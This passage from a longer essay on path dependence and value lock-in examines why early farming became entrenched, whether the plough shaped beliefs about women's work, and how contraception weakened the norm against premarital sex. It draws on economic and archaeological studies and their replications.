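Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022) reject this slow timetable in *When half is more than the whole*. They favour fast, deliberate domestication and argue that the proportions of the two kinds of scar should not be read so simply. A village that sowed a domesticated crop and also gathered wild grain nearby would leave a mixture of scars too. But the early emmer at el-Hemmeh shows no domesticated scars, which is hard to explain if the villagers already had a domesticated variety.

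### Food per hour of work

The economist Samuel Bowles tested whether farming was an easier way to get food, which would be the obvious reason to take it up. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* (2011), he compared recent foragers with recent farmers who used hand tools and had plenty of land, and estimated how many kilocalories each obtained per hour of work.

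The measured return on farming depends on which work and losses are counted. Suppose 100 hours in the field produce grain worth 300,000 kilocalories, or 3,000 an hour. If a third of the grain goes to seed, pests and rot, and husking and grinding the rest takes another 100 hours, the return falls to 1,000 an hour. After corrections of this kind, Bowles found an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour for farmed cereals and 1,662 for wild foods. Farming returned 63 percent as much as foraging, and 58 or 59 percent after Bowles allowed for the long wait until harvest and the risk of relying on a few crops.

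Recent farmers have metal blades and much better grain varieties than the first farmers had, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want. Both differences should make farming look better than it was. However, the first farmers probably had more land per person, so Bowles raised all the farming figures by 8 percent. The study's main weakness is its sample, which has 15 estimates for cereals but only five foraging populations, whose results vary widely. It also leaves out crops such as squash that need little processing. The study is good evidence against a large early advantage for farming, but the figure of 63 percent is rough.

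A little farming could still be worthwhile. Suppose a family can get 3,000 kilocalories an hour by hunting gazelle, 500 by collecting tiny grass seeds, and 1,000 by growing barley on a damp patch by the river. It would get more food by growing barley in the time it now spends collecting seeds, but less if it also gave up hunting time. This explains why people began to farm a little, but not why they later came to depend on crops. *Spread of the cycles* adds that some farming becomes worthwhile once a growing population has made wild food scarce, and that people can stop again if the pressure eases.

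### Who keeps the harvest

About half a century ago, two men among the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. Other members of the group harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone, as the Batek did with any large amount of food. The two men gave up farming. Bowles and the economist Jung-Kyoo Choi think this problem stopped most foragers from becoming farmers. *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (Bowles and Choi 2013) proposed that farming and private property had to arise together because each depended on the other. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi 2019) keeps the idea that each depended on the other but concludes that some private property probably came first.

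In the 2019 model, people meet in pairs and follow one of two norms. Sharers split all food equally and fight anyone known for refusing to share. Owners keep what they produce and usually leave other people's food alone, but sometimes dispute who it belongs to. Suppose each person's food is worth 10 and losing a fight subtracts 20. When everyone shares, each person gets 10 per meeting. If owners dispute possession 40 percent of the time, a lone owner among sharers loses 7 on average, because sharers keep fighting them. Owners do better than sharers only when they make up more than 85 percent of the group. If owners never disputed possession, the threshold would be 75 percent. Each norm is therefore stable once enough people follow it, much as each technology in Arthur's model becomes locked in once it is far enough ahead.

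If some people start farming, each harvests 12 but must put 3 back as seed. That leaves 9, slightly less than a forager gets. Among sharers, a farmer gives away half the harvest and supplies all the seed, which leaves 3, while a forager keeps 5. Among owners, farming does better than foraging because a field or a full granary is easier to claim than a wild herd. If disputes arise over 20 percent of harvests and 40 percent of wild food, the farmer averages 5.8 after losses from fights and the forager averages 4. People who already respect private property may therefore take up farming even though it produces less.

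Bowles and Choi suggest that this happened after the climate became warmer and steadier about 11,700 years ago, when more groups could stay in one place. Settled foragers had houses and stores that a family could plausibly call its own. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, people who lived from fishing probably owned their nets and stores before they grew beans and avocados. But property did not make farming inevitable, since foragers in California had well-established property and did not farm before Europeans arrived.

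The model works only if a large part of a group breaks the sharing norm at about the same time. That could happen by chance among a dozen households, but Bowles and Choi concede that it would take far too long in a village of a hundred families. They suggest that people in a village that size may have discussed the matter and agreed on new rules. They also accept that higher productivity could have started farming in some places. Evidence of ownership from before the invention of writing consists mostly of things like the hard-to-reach storerooms at Çatalhöyük, a 9,000-year-old town in Anatolia, where people seem to have kept crops privately while displaying the results of hunting in shared spaces.

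### How the way back closed

Farming needs far less land than foraging. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate that one hectare of early European wheat could provide more than two-thirds of the calories for a family of five. Recent foragers use an average of about 6,000 hectares for a family of that size. Settled families could also have children closer together, since parents no longer had to carry them from camp to camp. The archaeologist Stephen Shennan, whom Heller quotes in *Farmers, Evolution, Property Rights*, argues that settling down led people to have more children, and that more of those children survived.

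Suppose a valley of 600 square kilometres supports ten foraging families, or 50 people. They begin to farm, and their number doubles every 300 years. After 900 years there are 400 people in 80 families. At 1.5 hectares per family, their fields cover 1.2 square kilometres, about 0.2 percent of the valley, so nobody feels short of land. But wild food would still support only about 50 of them. A richer valley would start with more foragers, but the same growth would also raise their number above what its wild food could support.

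In such a valley, one family can still return to foraging because the other 79 leave most of the land alone. If all 80 families returned, most of the people would die, and the loss of life would be greater with each generation as the population grew. Parents did not intend this effect when they had more children. Keyboard layouts present the opposite problem, since a typist gains little by switching alone but everyone could switch together.

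Two other barriers to resuming foraging, the loss of foraging knowledge and contacts and the loss of wild land, probably came later. A forager's wealth consists largely of knowledge and contacts, and children who spend their days weeding learn less about hunting. Yet many farmers went on hunting and gathering for a long time. In eastern North America, Fuller and colleagues report, people had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago but relied more on wild nuts until about 2,000 years ago. Wild land also disappeared slowly. In northern China, large-scale forest clearing began about 5,000 years ago, thousands of years after people had domesticated millet. Neither barrier can have kept the first farmers from going back to foraging, but both would have made it harder for their descendants.

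Bowles suggests that farming groups had more reason to arm themselves, because stored grain and livestock are worth stealing, and that with their larger numbers they could take land from their neighbours. A group that went back to foraging would have needed more territory and had fewer people to defend it. Over time this favours farming societies even if their members are no better off, and Bowles notes that many early farmers were smaller and less healthy than the foragers before them. Some writers expect similar competition to favour societies that automate.

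### Did farmers come to value hierarchy?

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that values follow from how people obtain energy. The energy source limits how many people can live together, and population size affects which forms of organisation work. Societies whose values suit their organisation tend to outcompete the others. Mobile foragers own little and can all obtain weapons, so they dislike anyone who tries to dominate them, but Morris thinks they accept a fair amount of violence. Large farming societies need people to direct labour and defend land. Their members come to see kings, great wealth and the authority of husbands as proper, and to disapprove of violence their rulers have not authorised. People who live on fossil fuels mostly reject political and gender hierarchy again, and they tolerate violence the least of the three groups.

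Morris's book includes four replies. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes the values people hold from the values they ought to hold. A farmer who thought obedience to kings was only a requirement of agriculture would have trouble believing it was right. This counts against treating a value as good for its time just because it helped a society survive, though it doesn't refute Morris's causal claim. The classicist Richard Seaford attacks Morris's slogan that each age gets the thought it needs. He considers the slogan itself ideology because it makes the prevailing values look necessary. The historian Jonathan Spence doubts that Morris's broad categories can convey what people's lives were like. The novelist Margaret Atwood asks what would happen to modern values if the energy system collapsed.

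Morris's thesis has a problem of timing, because lasting inequality and states appeared long after farming began. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato 2024) finds that large differences in wealth among early farmers in western Eurasia were rare and did not last. Enduring inequality came at least 4,000 years after farming began. By Bowles and Choi's dates, the first state in southwest Asia appeared about 6,000 years after the first domesticated cereals. Highland New Guinea had crops for some 7,000 years without forming a state of its own. The thesis can accommodate these cases, since Morris places small gardening societies somewhere between foragers and the great agrarian states. But the explanation then depends less on farming than on the dense populations and governments that sometimes followed it.

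It is also hard to tell what most farmers valued. Graves and houses provide evidence of wealth, and the early texts that praise kings mostly come from people who worked for those kings. A peasant who bowed to a lord was following a norm, perhaps without believing that lords deserved it. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes how reputation can enforce agreements in small communities, whereas states back them with force. Obedience under threat is poor evidence of approval. Morris replies that ordinary people have common sense and would not have put up with unsuitable values for thousands of years. Yet farmers rebelled often enough to suggest that some did not accept those values.

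The case that farming changed norms about property is stronger than the case that it changed values about rank, because farming is hard to sustain if anyone may take the harvest. Even if Morris is right about rank, acceptance of hierarchy weakened once people had another source of energy. It had lasted for thousands of years in many places, but that is far short of value lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it.

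### Experiments with farming and returns to foraging

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow deny that farming was a trap. People grew crops for centuries without depending on them, dropped them when it suited them, and argued about how to live. Some societies accepted strong leaders in one season and did without them in the next. Slavery was common among foragers on the northern Pacific coast of North America but rare among their neighbours in California, and Graeber and Wengrow think the Californians rejected it on purpose.

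Graeber and Wengrow also cite the slow pace of domestication. Experiments suggest that a wild cereal could become fully domesticated in fewer than ten human generations, yet in southwest Asia it took 2,000 years or more. They infer that people deliberately kept farming from taking over their lives. A more mundane explanation is that people often topped up their seed from wild stands, which would have slowed domestication unintentionally. Villagers at Sharara and el-Hemmeh did not till every year, which is consistent with either explanation.

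There is strong evidence that people experimented with farming. Bowles and Choi list several false starts, including one at Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, where people cultivated wild cereals 23,000 years ago and apparently gave it up. Mixed economies were common too. In a sample of 870 small-scale societies, mostly from the twentieth century, 23 percent got at most 15 percent of their food from farming and another 23 percent got at least 85 percent. Bowles and Choi emphasise these two clusters, but more than half of the societies lay between them.

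Some established farmers did go back to gathering wild plants. The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller report in *Did Neolithic Farming Fail?* (2012) that people brought cereals to Britain around 4000 BC, but that from about 3300 BC many communities largely gave them up for wild foods such as hazelnuts. Cereals became important again only around 1500 BC. The population seems to have fallen before or during the change. People kept their cattle and pigs, so they did not return fully to foraging. The archaeologist Rosie Bishop disputes how far the pattern applies to Scotland, where some communities continued to grow barley.

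The Cheyenne of North America lived in farming villages until they acquired horses in the eighteenth century and moved onto the plains to hunt bison. The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesian farmers who settled the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. Their tropical crops would not grow in the cold climate, so they lived on seals, fish and wild plants.

These cases fit the population mechanism. Britain probably had fewer people to feed, the horse made hunting far more productive, and the Moriori had a small population on islands with plenty of seafood. In each case wild food could support the people who turned to it. Graeber and Wengrow's argument is therefore well supported for the first few thousand years of cultivation, when a group could still abandon its crops. They also have a good case that farmers could choose among different institutions, and Bowles and Choi's suggestion that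 large villages agreed on their property rules is consistent with this. But choosing institutions did not reduce the number of people to feed. The villagers of ancient Egypt might have changed who owned the fields, but the Nile valley did not have enough wild food for all of them.

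## The plough and beliefs about women's work

The remains of early farming villages show little about what the villagers thought was right, but researchers can ask farmers' descendants what they believe about women's work. Between 1999 and 2004, the World Values Survey asked people in 62 countries whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. In Iceland 3.6 percent agreed, compared with 99.6 percent in Egypt. The Danish economist Ester Boserup had suggested in 1970 that such differences stem partly from whether people's ancestors farmed with a plough. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), a prominent persistence study that has also drawn detailed criticism.

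### From a heavy tool to a belief

Boserup contrasted the plough with shifting cultivation, in which people clear a plot, work it with hoes or digging sticks and later move on. Men have an advantage in ploughing because it takes upper-body strength, a firm grip and bursts of power to pull the plough or control the animal pulling it. Ploughed fields also need less weeding, a job that usually fell to women and children. Ploughing is also harder to combine with child care. Someone minding a small child can put down a hoe at any moment, but cannot easily leave an ox team halfway across a field or let a toddler play near it.

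Preparing the soil takes about a third of all the time people spend on farm work, so the plough can change who works in the fields. Men in plough societies tended to farm, while women specialised in work in the home. Boserup argues that this practice becomes a belief, as people who live with it come to see the home as a woman's natural place. The belief then survives after families move to towns, where most jobs do not require physical strength.

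Alesina and colleagues suggest several reasons why beliefs about women's work might survive. General beliefs about the right thing to do save people the effort of working out each decision afresh, so people keep using them even where they fit badly. A society may also write its beliefs about women's work into laws on property, voting or parental leave. Or it may specialise in heavy industry, which offers women few jobs, so people lose less by keeping those beliefs.

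This could have happened without anyone planning it. Farmers could take up the plough simply because it let them prepare more land in a short planting season. The hypothesis concerns only whether women work outside the home, not whether they work longer hours or have worse lives under one kind of farming than another.

### Joining old records to modern surveys

To check the early steps, Alesina and colleagues used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, in which the anthropologist George Peter Murdock described 1,265 ethnic groups as they were before industrialisation. Of the 1,156 groups with information on plough use, 159 had the plough. The atlas rates women's part in farm work from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women do). Plough groups scored 0.88 lower than otherwise similar groups, a large gap when the average is 3. In a smaller, more detailed sample, women in plough societies did less of every farm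 task, especially planting. Their work outside farming differed little, except that they also carried fewer loads.

To connect these groups with people alive today, the three economists matched 7,612 modern languages to the groups in the atlas. They combined the matches with a population map to estimate the share of people in each country whose ancestors used the plough. They compared countries that were alike in other respects, including the quality of their ancestors' land, tropical climate, large domestic animals, density of settlement, political hierarchy and present income.

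The table gives their main results in percentage points. Each figure is the estimated difference between people whose ancestors all used the plough and people whose ancestors never did.

| Comparison | Women in the labour force | Agreement that men have more right to scarce jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 12.4 lower | – |
| Survey respondents on the same continent | 17.7 lower | 19.3 higher |
| Survey respondents in the same country | 0.2 lower | 10.0 higher |
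| Ethnic groups in the same district, eight countries | 4.0 lower | – |
| Immigrants' daughters in the United States | 4.3 to 6.2 lower | – |
| Immigrants' children in Europe | – | 7.0 to 9.4 higher |

A gap of 12.4 points is large, since on average about 51 percent of women were in the labour force. Yet plough history accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in women's employment between countries. In countries with a history of plough use, the share of firms with a woman among their owners is also 15.2 points lower, and the share of women in parliament is 4.8 points lower, although the difference in parliament is statistically significant only after adjusting for income. A result is conventionally called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time.

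Comparisons within countries give much weaker results. The employment gap disappears, and the gap in attitudes falls by half and just misses statistical significance. Alesina and colleagues blame poor measurement, because they had to guess people's ancestry from their district when the survey recorded only where they lived. In censuses from eight countries that did record ethnicity, covering about 4.5 million women, the employment gap reappears at 4 percentage points. Mongolia and the Philippines do not fit the pattern. In Mongolia, even the plough-using groups got only 6 to 15 percent of their food from farming, so Boserup's reasoning would predict no effect there. Nobody has a good explanation for the result in the Philippines.

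Almost all Europeans descend from plough users, so the hypothesis cannot explain why beliefs differ within Western Europe.

### Did the plough come first?

Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. In that case, their existing beliefs about women would explain both the plough's adoption and the modern survey answers. Alesina and colleagues first added further controls, including inheritance rules, wars, communist rule, oil production and religion. The estimated gap in women's employment stayed between 9.2 and 14.6 points. Religion reduced it most, from 12.4 points to 9.9 when added alone, but Boserup thought the plough had influenced religious customs such as veiling. If she was right, controlling for religion removes part of the plough's effect.

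No list of controls can be complete, so they also used an instrument, something that affected whether people took up the plough but has no other connection with their descendants' views of women. If women's employment varies with the instrument, the plough must be the reason. The instrument was the kind of grain that ancestral land could grow. Wheat, barley and rye benefit from ploughing because farmers must prepare a lot of land quickly. Sorghum and millet benefit much less, although people use both groups of grain for similar foods and get similar yields.

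Moving from land that cannot grow wheat, barley or rye to land entirely suited to them raises the estimated share of plough users by 0.74 and lowers women's employment by 10.6 points. If land type affects women's employment only through the plough, the plough's full effect is a reduction of about 14 points (10.6 ÷ 0.74). Combining this with the figures for sorghum and millet gives a reduction of 21.6 points.

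The results for the second group of grains, sorghum and millet, cast doubt on the method. Land suited to these grains has no clear relation to plough use, so if it affected women's employment only through the plough, it should have no clear relation to employment either. But women's employment is 18.9 points higher among people whose ancestors came from such land, so something besides the plough must connect these places with women's work. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the two instruments agree for women's employment, though not for firm ownership or seats in parliament. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018), a paper on what researchers can still learn when such assumptions fail, uses the two crop measures as an example. The instrument therefore gives weak support to the best-known result, on women's employment.

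### Immigrants' children

Historical plough use could reduce women's employment through people's beliefs, or through laws and industries that leave women fewer opportunities. Emigrants take their beliefs with them but not their country's laws and industries, so Alesina and colleagues compared people raised in the same country whose parents had emigrated from different countries. This comparison provides the most direct evidence that the plough affected values.

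Among about 57,000 daughters of immigrants in the United States, those whose parents came from a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough were 4.3 to 6.2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than those in the same state whose parents came from a country where no one's ancestors did. Among married women the gap was 9.4 to 13.6 points, and a husband's plough ancestry also predicted lower employment for his wife. In Europe, immigrants' children with plough ancestry were more likely to agree that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce.

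These gaps are 35 to 50 percent as large as the corresponding gaps between whole populations. Alesina and colleagues infer that the transmission of beliefs may account for roughly that share of the plough's effect, and that laws, markets and industries account for the rest. The division is rough because emigrants are not typical of their country, and their children often grow up among neighbours from the same place, who may recreate its customs. Parents also pass on genes, which this comparison cannot separate from what they teach.

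### The risk of a chance finding

In the review *Persistence*, Jaime Sevilla re-analysed the plough study and six others, and rated the plough correlation "weak", partly because of the number of outcomes tested. If researchers test five unrelated outcomes that the plough doesn't affect, and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A common correction replaces each p-value *p* with 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. For the daughters of immigrants, this raises Sevilla's p-value from 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, to 0.21.

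Sevilla's estimate for whole countries also becomes insignificant after correcting for multiple tests, even if one corrects for only two. In that estimate, plough ancestry one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely values spread around their average) goes with female employment 0.32 standard deviations lower. But the outcome depends on which version of the analysis one corrects. The published gap of 12.4 points has a standard error, or margin of uncertainty, of 3.0, so correcting for five tests makes no practical difference. The version with every control at once gives 9.2 points with a standard error of 4.3, which is insignificant after the same correction. The correction is also strict here, because it treats the five outcomes as unrelated and ignores that Boserup had predicted the direction of the results decades earlier.

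When the true effect is small, significant results from a noisy study will also overstate it on average, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. Using effect sizes from earlier research, Sevilla calculated that a significant result from this country comparison would overstate the true effect about ninefold. This figure depends heavily on which earlier research is used.

Adjusting for income may create a misleading link between the plough and low female employment. Suppose a plough history and women's employment both make a country richer. Among equally rich countries, those without a plough history would then probably have more women at work, even if neither factor affected the other. When Sevilla left out income, the gap for immigrants' daughters shrank and *p* rose to 0.41. Alesina and colleagues say that their own results are similar without the adjustment.

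Findings for Europe conflict more sharply. Alesina and colleagues report that the link between plough ancestry and unequal attitudes among immigrants' children is half as strong when income is left out. Sevilla could not reproduce their result and found that the link reversed direction depending on whether income was included.

### Countries that resemble their neighbours

Neighbouring countries share climates, religions, laws and much else, so it is easy to find correlations between things that have no connection. For example, twenty countries might form two blocks of ten, with the plough used everywhere in the eastern block and nowhere in the western one. Customs about women's work might arise by accident but spread through a whole block, with each block equally likely to become restrictive or relaxed. The chance that the east is restrictive and the west relaxed would then be one in four.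 A formula that treats the twenty countries as independent would put it at about one in a million.

The economist Morgan Kelly argued in 2019 that this problem affects many persistence studies. One way to check for it is to see whether the part of each country's result that the analysis fails to explain is similar in nearby countries. If it is, there are fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Sevilla found this pattern in the plough data. The published uncertainty may therefore be too small, although this does not prove the correlation false.

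Vu (2025), in *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality*, addressed the problem more directly with a model in which countries can influence one another according to distance. In a sample of 141 countries, a full plough history was still associated with a female employment rate 11.0 to 18.5 percentage points lower, depending on the controls. This is good evidence that resemblance between neighbours does not explain the whole link, although such models must assume how influence declines with distance.

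### What the replications found

Vu tested the comparison between countries in several other ways. Plough use does not significantly predict how many men work, as it should if the plough had changed the whole labour market. The link with women's employment appears in every year from 1991 to 2022. A missing factor could explain the link away only if it were at least 1.3 times as closely related to plough use as the existing controls are. The link with a broad index of women's political power is less stable. It is mostly significant from 1975 to 2008 and absent before the 1970s and after 2008.

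The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue built an index of how far a people's oral traditions portray men as more violent, active and independent than women and less involved in the home. Vu used this index as another kind of evidence and found that countries with more plough ancestry score higher. This fits the claim that the plough changed norms, but people may have held such ideas before they began to plough.

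*The effect of plough agriculture on gender roles* (Baiardi and Naghi, 2024) repeated the study with machine-learning methods that allow the controls to interact and have nonlinear effects. The results suggest an even larger negative effect. This makes it less likely that the original finding came from an oversimplified equation, but it does not rule out the influence of unmeasured factors.

The findings on immigrants' children are less secure. Vu used a newer survey of second-generation migrants in 75 countries, with parents from 127, and found no significant relation between plough ancestry and their views on who should get scarce jobs. The new sample has more countries but far fewer people, at most 5,846 compared with more than 15,000 in the original European data. With full controls, the estimate on a five-point scale is −0.03, with a range of uncertainty from about −0.37 to 0.32, which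 includes the original European estimate of 0.22. The original result therefore still lacks independent support, but Vu's result does not show that it was wrong.

These studies provide fairly convincing evidence of the link across countries, but they don't settle what explains it. Sevilla takes the small effect among immigrants' children as a sign that the plough's influence works mostly through laws and other external conditions. Alesina and colleagues also attribute at least half of the effect to such conditions, so the two interpretations are closer than the word "weak" suggests. They differ over whether the rest of the effect is large enough to detect.

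### How strong and how lasting are such effects?

The other studies in Sevilla's review also look for a correlation across centuries, then for evidence of cause, and then for signs that parents passed a trait on to their children. One links the medieval Western Church to individualism today, and another links the slave trade to mistrust in parts of Africa. Sevilla found the correlation with the Church the most robust of the seven, although that study has no natural experiment to establish the cause. The finding on mistrust passed more of the causal tests, but it disappears without the respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria, about a quarter of the sample.

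Sevilla pooled the seven correlations and estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in the historical condition goes with a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations today. The estimate for causal effects is 0.11. Women's employment has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points between countries, so these figures would mean gaps of roughly 4 and 2 points.

Sevilla calls the pooling naive, and both numbers are best treated as rough. The pooling ignores whether each effect was positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. It also uses the results that had best survived criticism. The causal figure has a standard error of only 0.02, but nearly all its weight comes from two studies, one on African mistrust and one on Italian cities that governed themselves in the Middle Ages. The plough study contributes almost nothing because its causal estimate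 is so uncertain. Still, a typical effect of this size would mean that most of the variation between societies has other causes.

It is still unclear whether such effects fade. Sevilla found no clear relation between an effect's strength and its age across the seven studies, but seven such different cases were unlikely to reveal one. Following one effect over time is more informative, though the results can still be puzzling. German towns that attacked Jews during the Black Death were more likely to do so again in the 1920s and 1930s, yet the medieval attacks barely predict the anti-Jewish riots of the early nineteenth century. The researchers who found this think that the prejudice surfaces only under certain conditions, but Sevilla was not persuaded.

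The evidence on whether the plough's influence has faded is also mixed. Alesina and colleagues found links of similar size in data from the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests little fading over half a century. *Traditional Agricultural Practices and the Sex Ratio Today* reports that populations with plough ancestry have more males per female, and that the difference is larger in older generations. Parents may have come to favour sons less. But if neglect raises girls' death rates, the losses could also accumulate as a generation ages, which would produce the same pattern without any change in belief.

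### Stable climates and lasting traditions

Traditions may last longer in some places than in others. In 2021, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, two of the economists behind the plough study, proposed an explanation. Working out the best way to live takes more effort than copying one's elders, and copying works well if the world has changed little since the elders learned their ways. If conditions keep changing, old customs fit badly and people gain more by finding out for themselves. According to Vu, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied from one twenty-year generation to the next between 500 and 1900. They found that people whose ancestors had lived through less variation kept more of their traditions, both when comparing countries and when comparing people of different origins within the same country.

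Vu applied the idea to the plough. Among second-generation migrants in the newer survey, plough ancestry predicted less equal attitudes if their ancestors' climate had been stable, and the link weakened as instability increased. This might explain why the average effect in that survey was close to zero.

However, the pattern is stronger than Giuliano and Nunn's theory predicts. In one version of Vu's analysis, the effect of plough ancestry on the five-point scale is 0.51 − 2.69 × instability. The effect is about 0.24 at an instability of 0.10, zero at 0.19, and about −0.21 at 0.27, the average for these migrants. The negative effect would mean that plough ancestry makes people's views *more* equal, whereas the theory predicts only that a tradition will fade in an unstable climate. Some other feature of these countries may be involved, or a straight line may fit the relation poorly. In the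 original American and European samples, the same pattern is too weak to distinguish from chance.

The general idea is plausible, even if this application of it is uncertain. If the idea is right, norms persist partly because their surroundings are stable, and rapid change could loosen even very old ones. Giuliano and Nunn mention the village of Peri on the island of Manus and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, where people gave up long-standing traditions within a generation of contact with Europeans.

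### A lasting norm can still change

Persistence studies measure differences between groups, and a difference can last while every group changes. Suppose that 30 percent of women have jobs in a country with a plough history and 42 percent in a similar country without one. Fifty years later the figures are 60 and 72 percent. The gap is still 12 points, so a persistence study would find the same effect of the plough as before. But the share of women with jobs has doubled in the plough country, and most people there have probably changed their minds about whether women should have them.

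Something like this happened in the United States, even though most people there descend from plough users. Among women aged 35 to 44, the share in the labour force rose from 25 percent in 1950 to 46 percent in 1970, and norms about women's employment began to change dramatically in the late 1960s. Economic growth, medical advances, new household technology and later methods of contraception all contributed. In other countries, communist governments deliberately brought women into paid work.

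Boserup's hypothesis, if correct, therefore describes strong path dependence but not value lock-in. A choice of farming tool would have shifted beliefs about women for many centuries, even in places where hardly anyone farms now. But the range of likely values is still wide. Egypt has one of the oldest plough traditions and Iceland's settlers also came from ploughing societies, yet the two countries were at opposite ends of the survey.

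## Contraception and the morality of sex before marriage

Beliefs about women's work may have outlasted the plough farming they came from by many generations. The rule against sex before marriage was also very old, but in the United States it lost much of its force within about three generations. In *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years*, Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner (2014) estimate that the share of American women who had had sex before marriage by age 19 rose from 6 percent in 1900 to 75 percent in the early 2000s.

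Approval changed later than behaviour. In national surveys such as Gallup's, only 15 percent of women in 1968 thought that sex before marriage was not wrong, or was wrong only sometimes, though about 40 percent of 19-year-old women had already had premarital sex. By 1983, 45 percent of women held that view and 73 percent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, so the norm was much weaker but had not disappeared.

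Courts once enforced the rule against sex before marriage. In 1601 a court in Lancashire, England, ordered that an unmarried couple with a child be publicly whipped. In New Haven, Connecticut, 69 percent of criminal cases between 1710 and 1750 were for premarital sex.

### Shame as protection against a costly birth

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues explain the change with an economic model. A young woman weighs the enjoyment of sex against the chance of having a child outside marriage. Such a birth would reduce her earnings and her prospects of marrying well, and make her feel ashamed. Her parents can increase the shame through moral teaching, which takes time and effort. They do it because they care how well she will live as an adult. Friends who are having sex make her feel less ashamed.

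Better contraception lowers the risk of pregnancy, so more young women choose to have sex. Each then has more friends who have made the same choice. Parents have less to gain from teaching shame, so they teach less of it, and their daughters grow up with a weaker norm.

A simplified calculation shows why parents would teach less shame. Suppose a birth outside marriage costs a woman 100 units in lost earnings and marriage prospects, and her parents' teaching would add 40 units of shame. Suppose each unit of expected cost deters one woman in 100. These numbers are invented, but the pregnancy risks in the table are the model's estimates for a sexually active woman over her teenage years.

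| | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of pregnancy | 45% | 20% |
| Expected cost of sex without shame | 45 | 20 |
| Expected cost of sex with shame | 63 | 28 |
| Women whom the teaching deters, per 100 | 18 | 8 |
| Average loss prevented per daughter | 8.1 | 1.6 |

The last row multiplies the share of women deterred by the expected loss each of them avoids, which for 1900 is 0.18 × 45. If teaching takes parents 5 units of effort, it is worthwhile in 1900 but not in 2000. The risk falls by slightly more than half, but the benefit of teaching falls by four-fifths, because lower risk both weakens the threat of shame as a deterrent and reduces the expected loss that each deterred woman avoids.

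In the full model, safer sex also brings more women close to choosing it, so teaching can deter more of them and parents have a reason to teach more. In the simulation, this cancels out the effect of lower risk until the 1980s, when parental teaching drops sharply.

Churches and governments had their own reason to discourage births outside marriage, because they paid for poor and abandoned children. An English statute of 1610 sent a woman to a house of correction for a year if her child might need support from the parish. Some parishes in eighteenth-century Ireland paid a "lifter" to collect abandoned babies and leave them in a neighbouring parish. One lifter moved 27 babies in a year, and seven died in her care. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues extend their model to include a church that pressures parents, and this pressure also declines as contraception improves.

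### How well the model fits

When only the risk of pregnancy changes, the simulated share of women who have sex before marriage rises from 26 to 64 percent. Adding the church to the model lowers the starting figure to 17 percent, still well above the actual 6 percent. The model accounts for more than half of the actual rise. Most of the simulated change comes directly from lower risk. If parents had kept teaching as much shame as in 1900, the simulated share would still have reached 53 percent.

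Some separate evidence suggests that shame affects behaviour. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a survey of American secondary-school students who were interviewed in the mid-1990s and again about two years later. Among girls who had not had sex by the first interview, those who expected to feel one standard deviation less shame were about 5 percentage points more likely to have had it by the second. This is only a correlation, and it does not show that the shame came from parents' teaching.

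The model explains changes in approval less well than changes in behaviour. It has no separate measure of approval, and treats the share of a generation that approves of sex before marriage as equal to the share that had it. Approval then lags behind behaviour only because older generations take time to die out. But approval rose too fast for this to be the only cause. If adult life lasts about 60 years, only a quarter of adult women are replaced in 15 years. Even if three-quarters of the newcomers approved and none of the women they replaced had, approval would have risen by 19 percentage points between 1968 and 1983, but it rose by 30. The large generation born after the Second World War explains part of the difference, but many older women probably changed their minds too.

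Contraception did not improve much in those years either. The chance that a sexually active teenager would become pregnant within a year, averaged over all methods, including none, was 54 percent in the late 1960s and still 48 percent in the early 1980s. Something else must have sped up the change in opinion. Feminism may have contributed, or people who had privately stopped objecting may have found out that many others had too.

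It is also unclear whether values changed or only a norm. Parents in the model always want a good life for their daughter, and they drop a rule that no longer does much to secure it. Many real parents may have thought this way, but others saw chastity as good in itself. The Catholic Church's position is hard to explain solely by a wish to reduce births outside marriage. That wish would have given it reason to welcome contraception, yet in 1968 the pope forbade Catholics to use the pill.

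If the model is broadly right, contraception weakened the established norm against sex before marriage by removing much of the danger that the norm protected people from. Some rules survive after losing their practical purpose, as many religious rules about food have. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the rule about sex was more fragile because people strongly wanted to break it and contraception made it easier to do so in private.

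### The pill, marriage and careers

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think it had little effect on teenagers' behaviour because few of them used it. But two influential studies concluded that the pill changed when women married, when they had children and what work they did.

Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, used differences between state laws. By 1965 the pill was common among young married women, but an unmarried woman below the age of majority, which was 21 in most states, generally needed her parents' consent to get it. An unmarried 18-year-old could legally get the pill without that consent in only nine states in 1969, but in 30 by 1971.

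Suppose the share of women who marry before 23 falls from 45 to 38 percent in a state that changes its law, and from 45 to 40 percent in a state that does not. The second state shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the law's estimated effect is the extra 2-point fall in the first. This estimate is sound only if nothing else that affects marriage changed in the first state at the same time.

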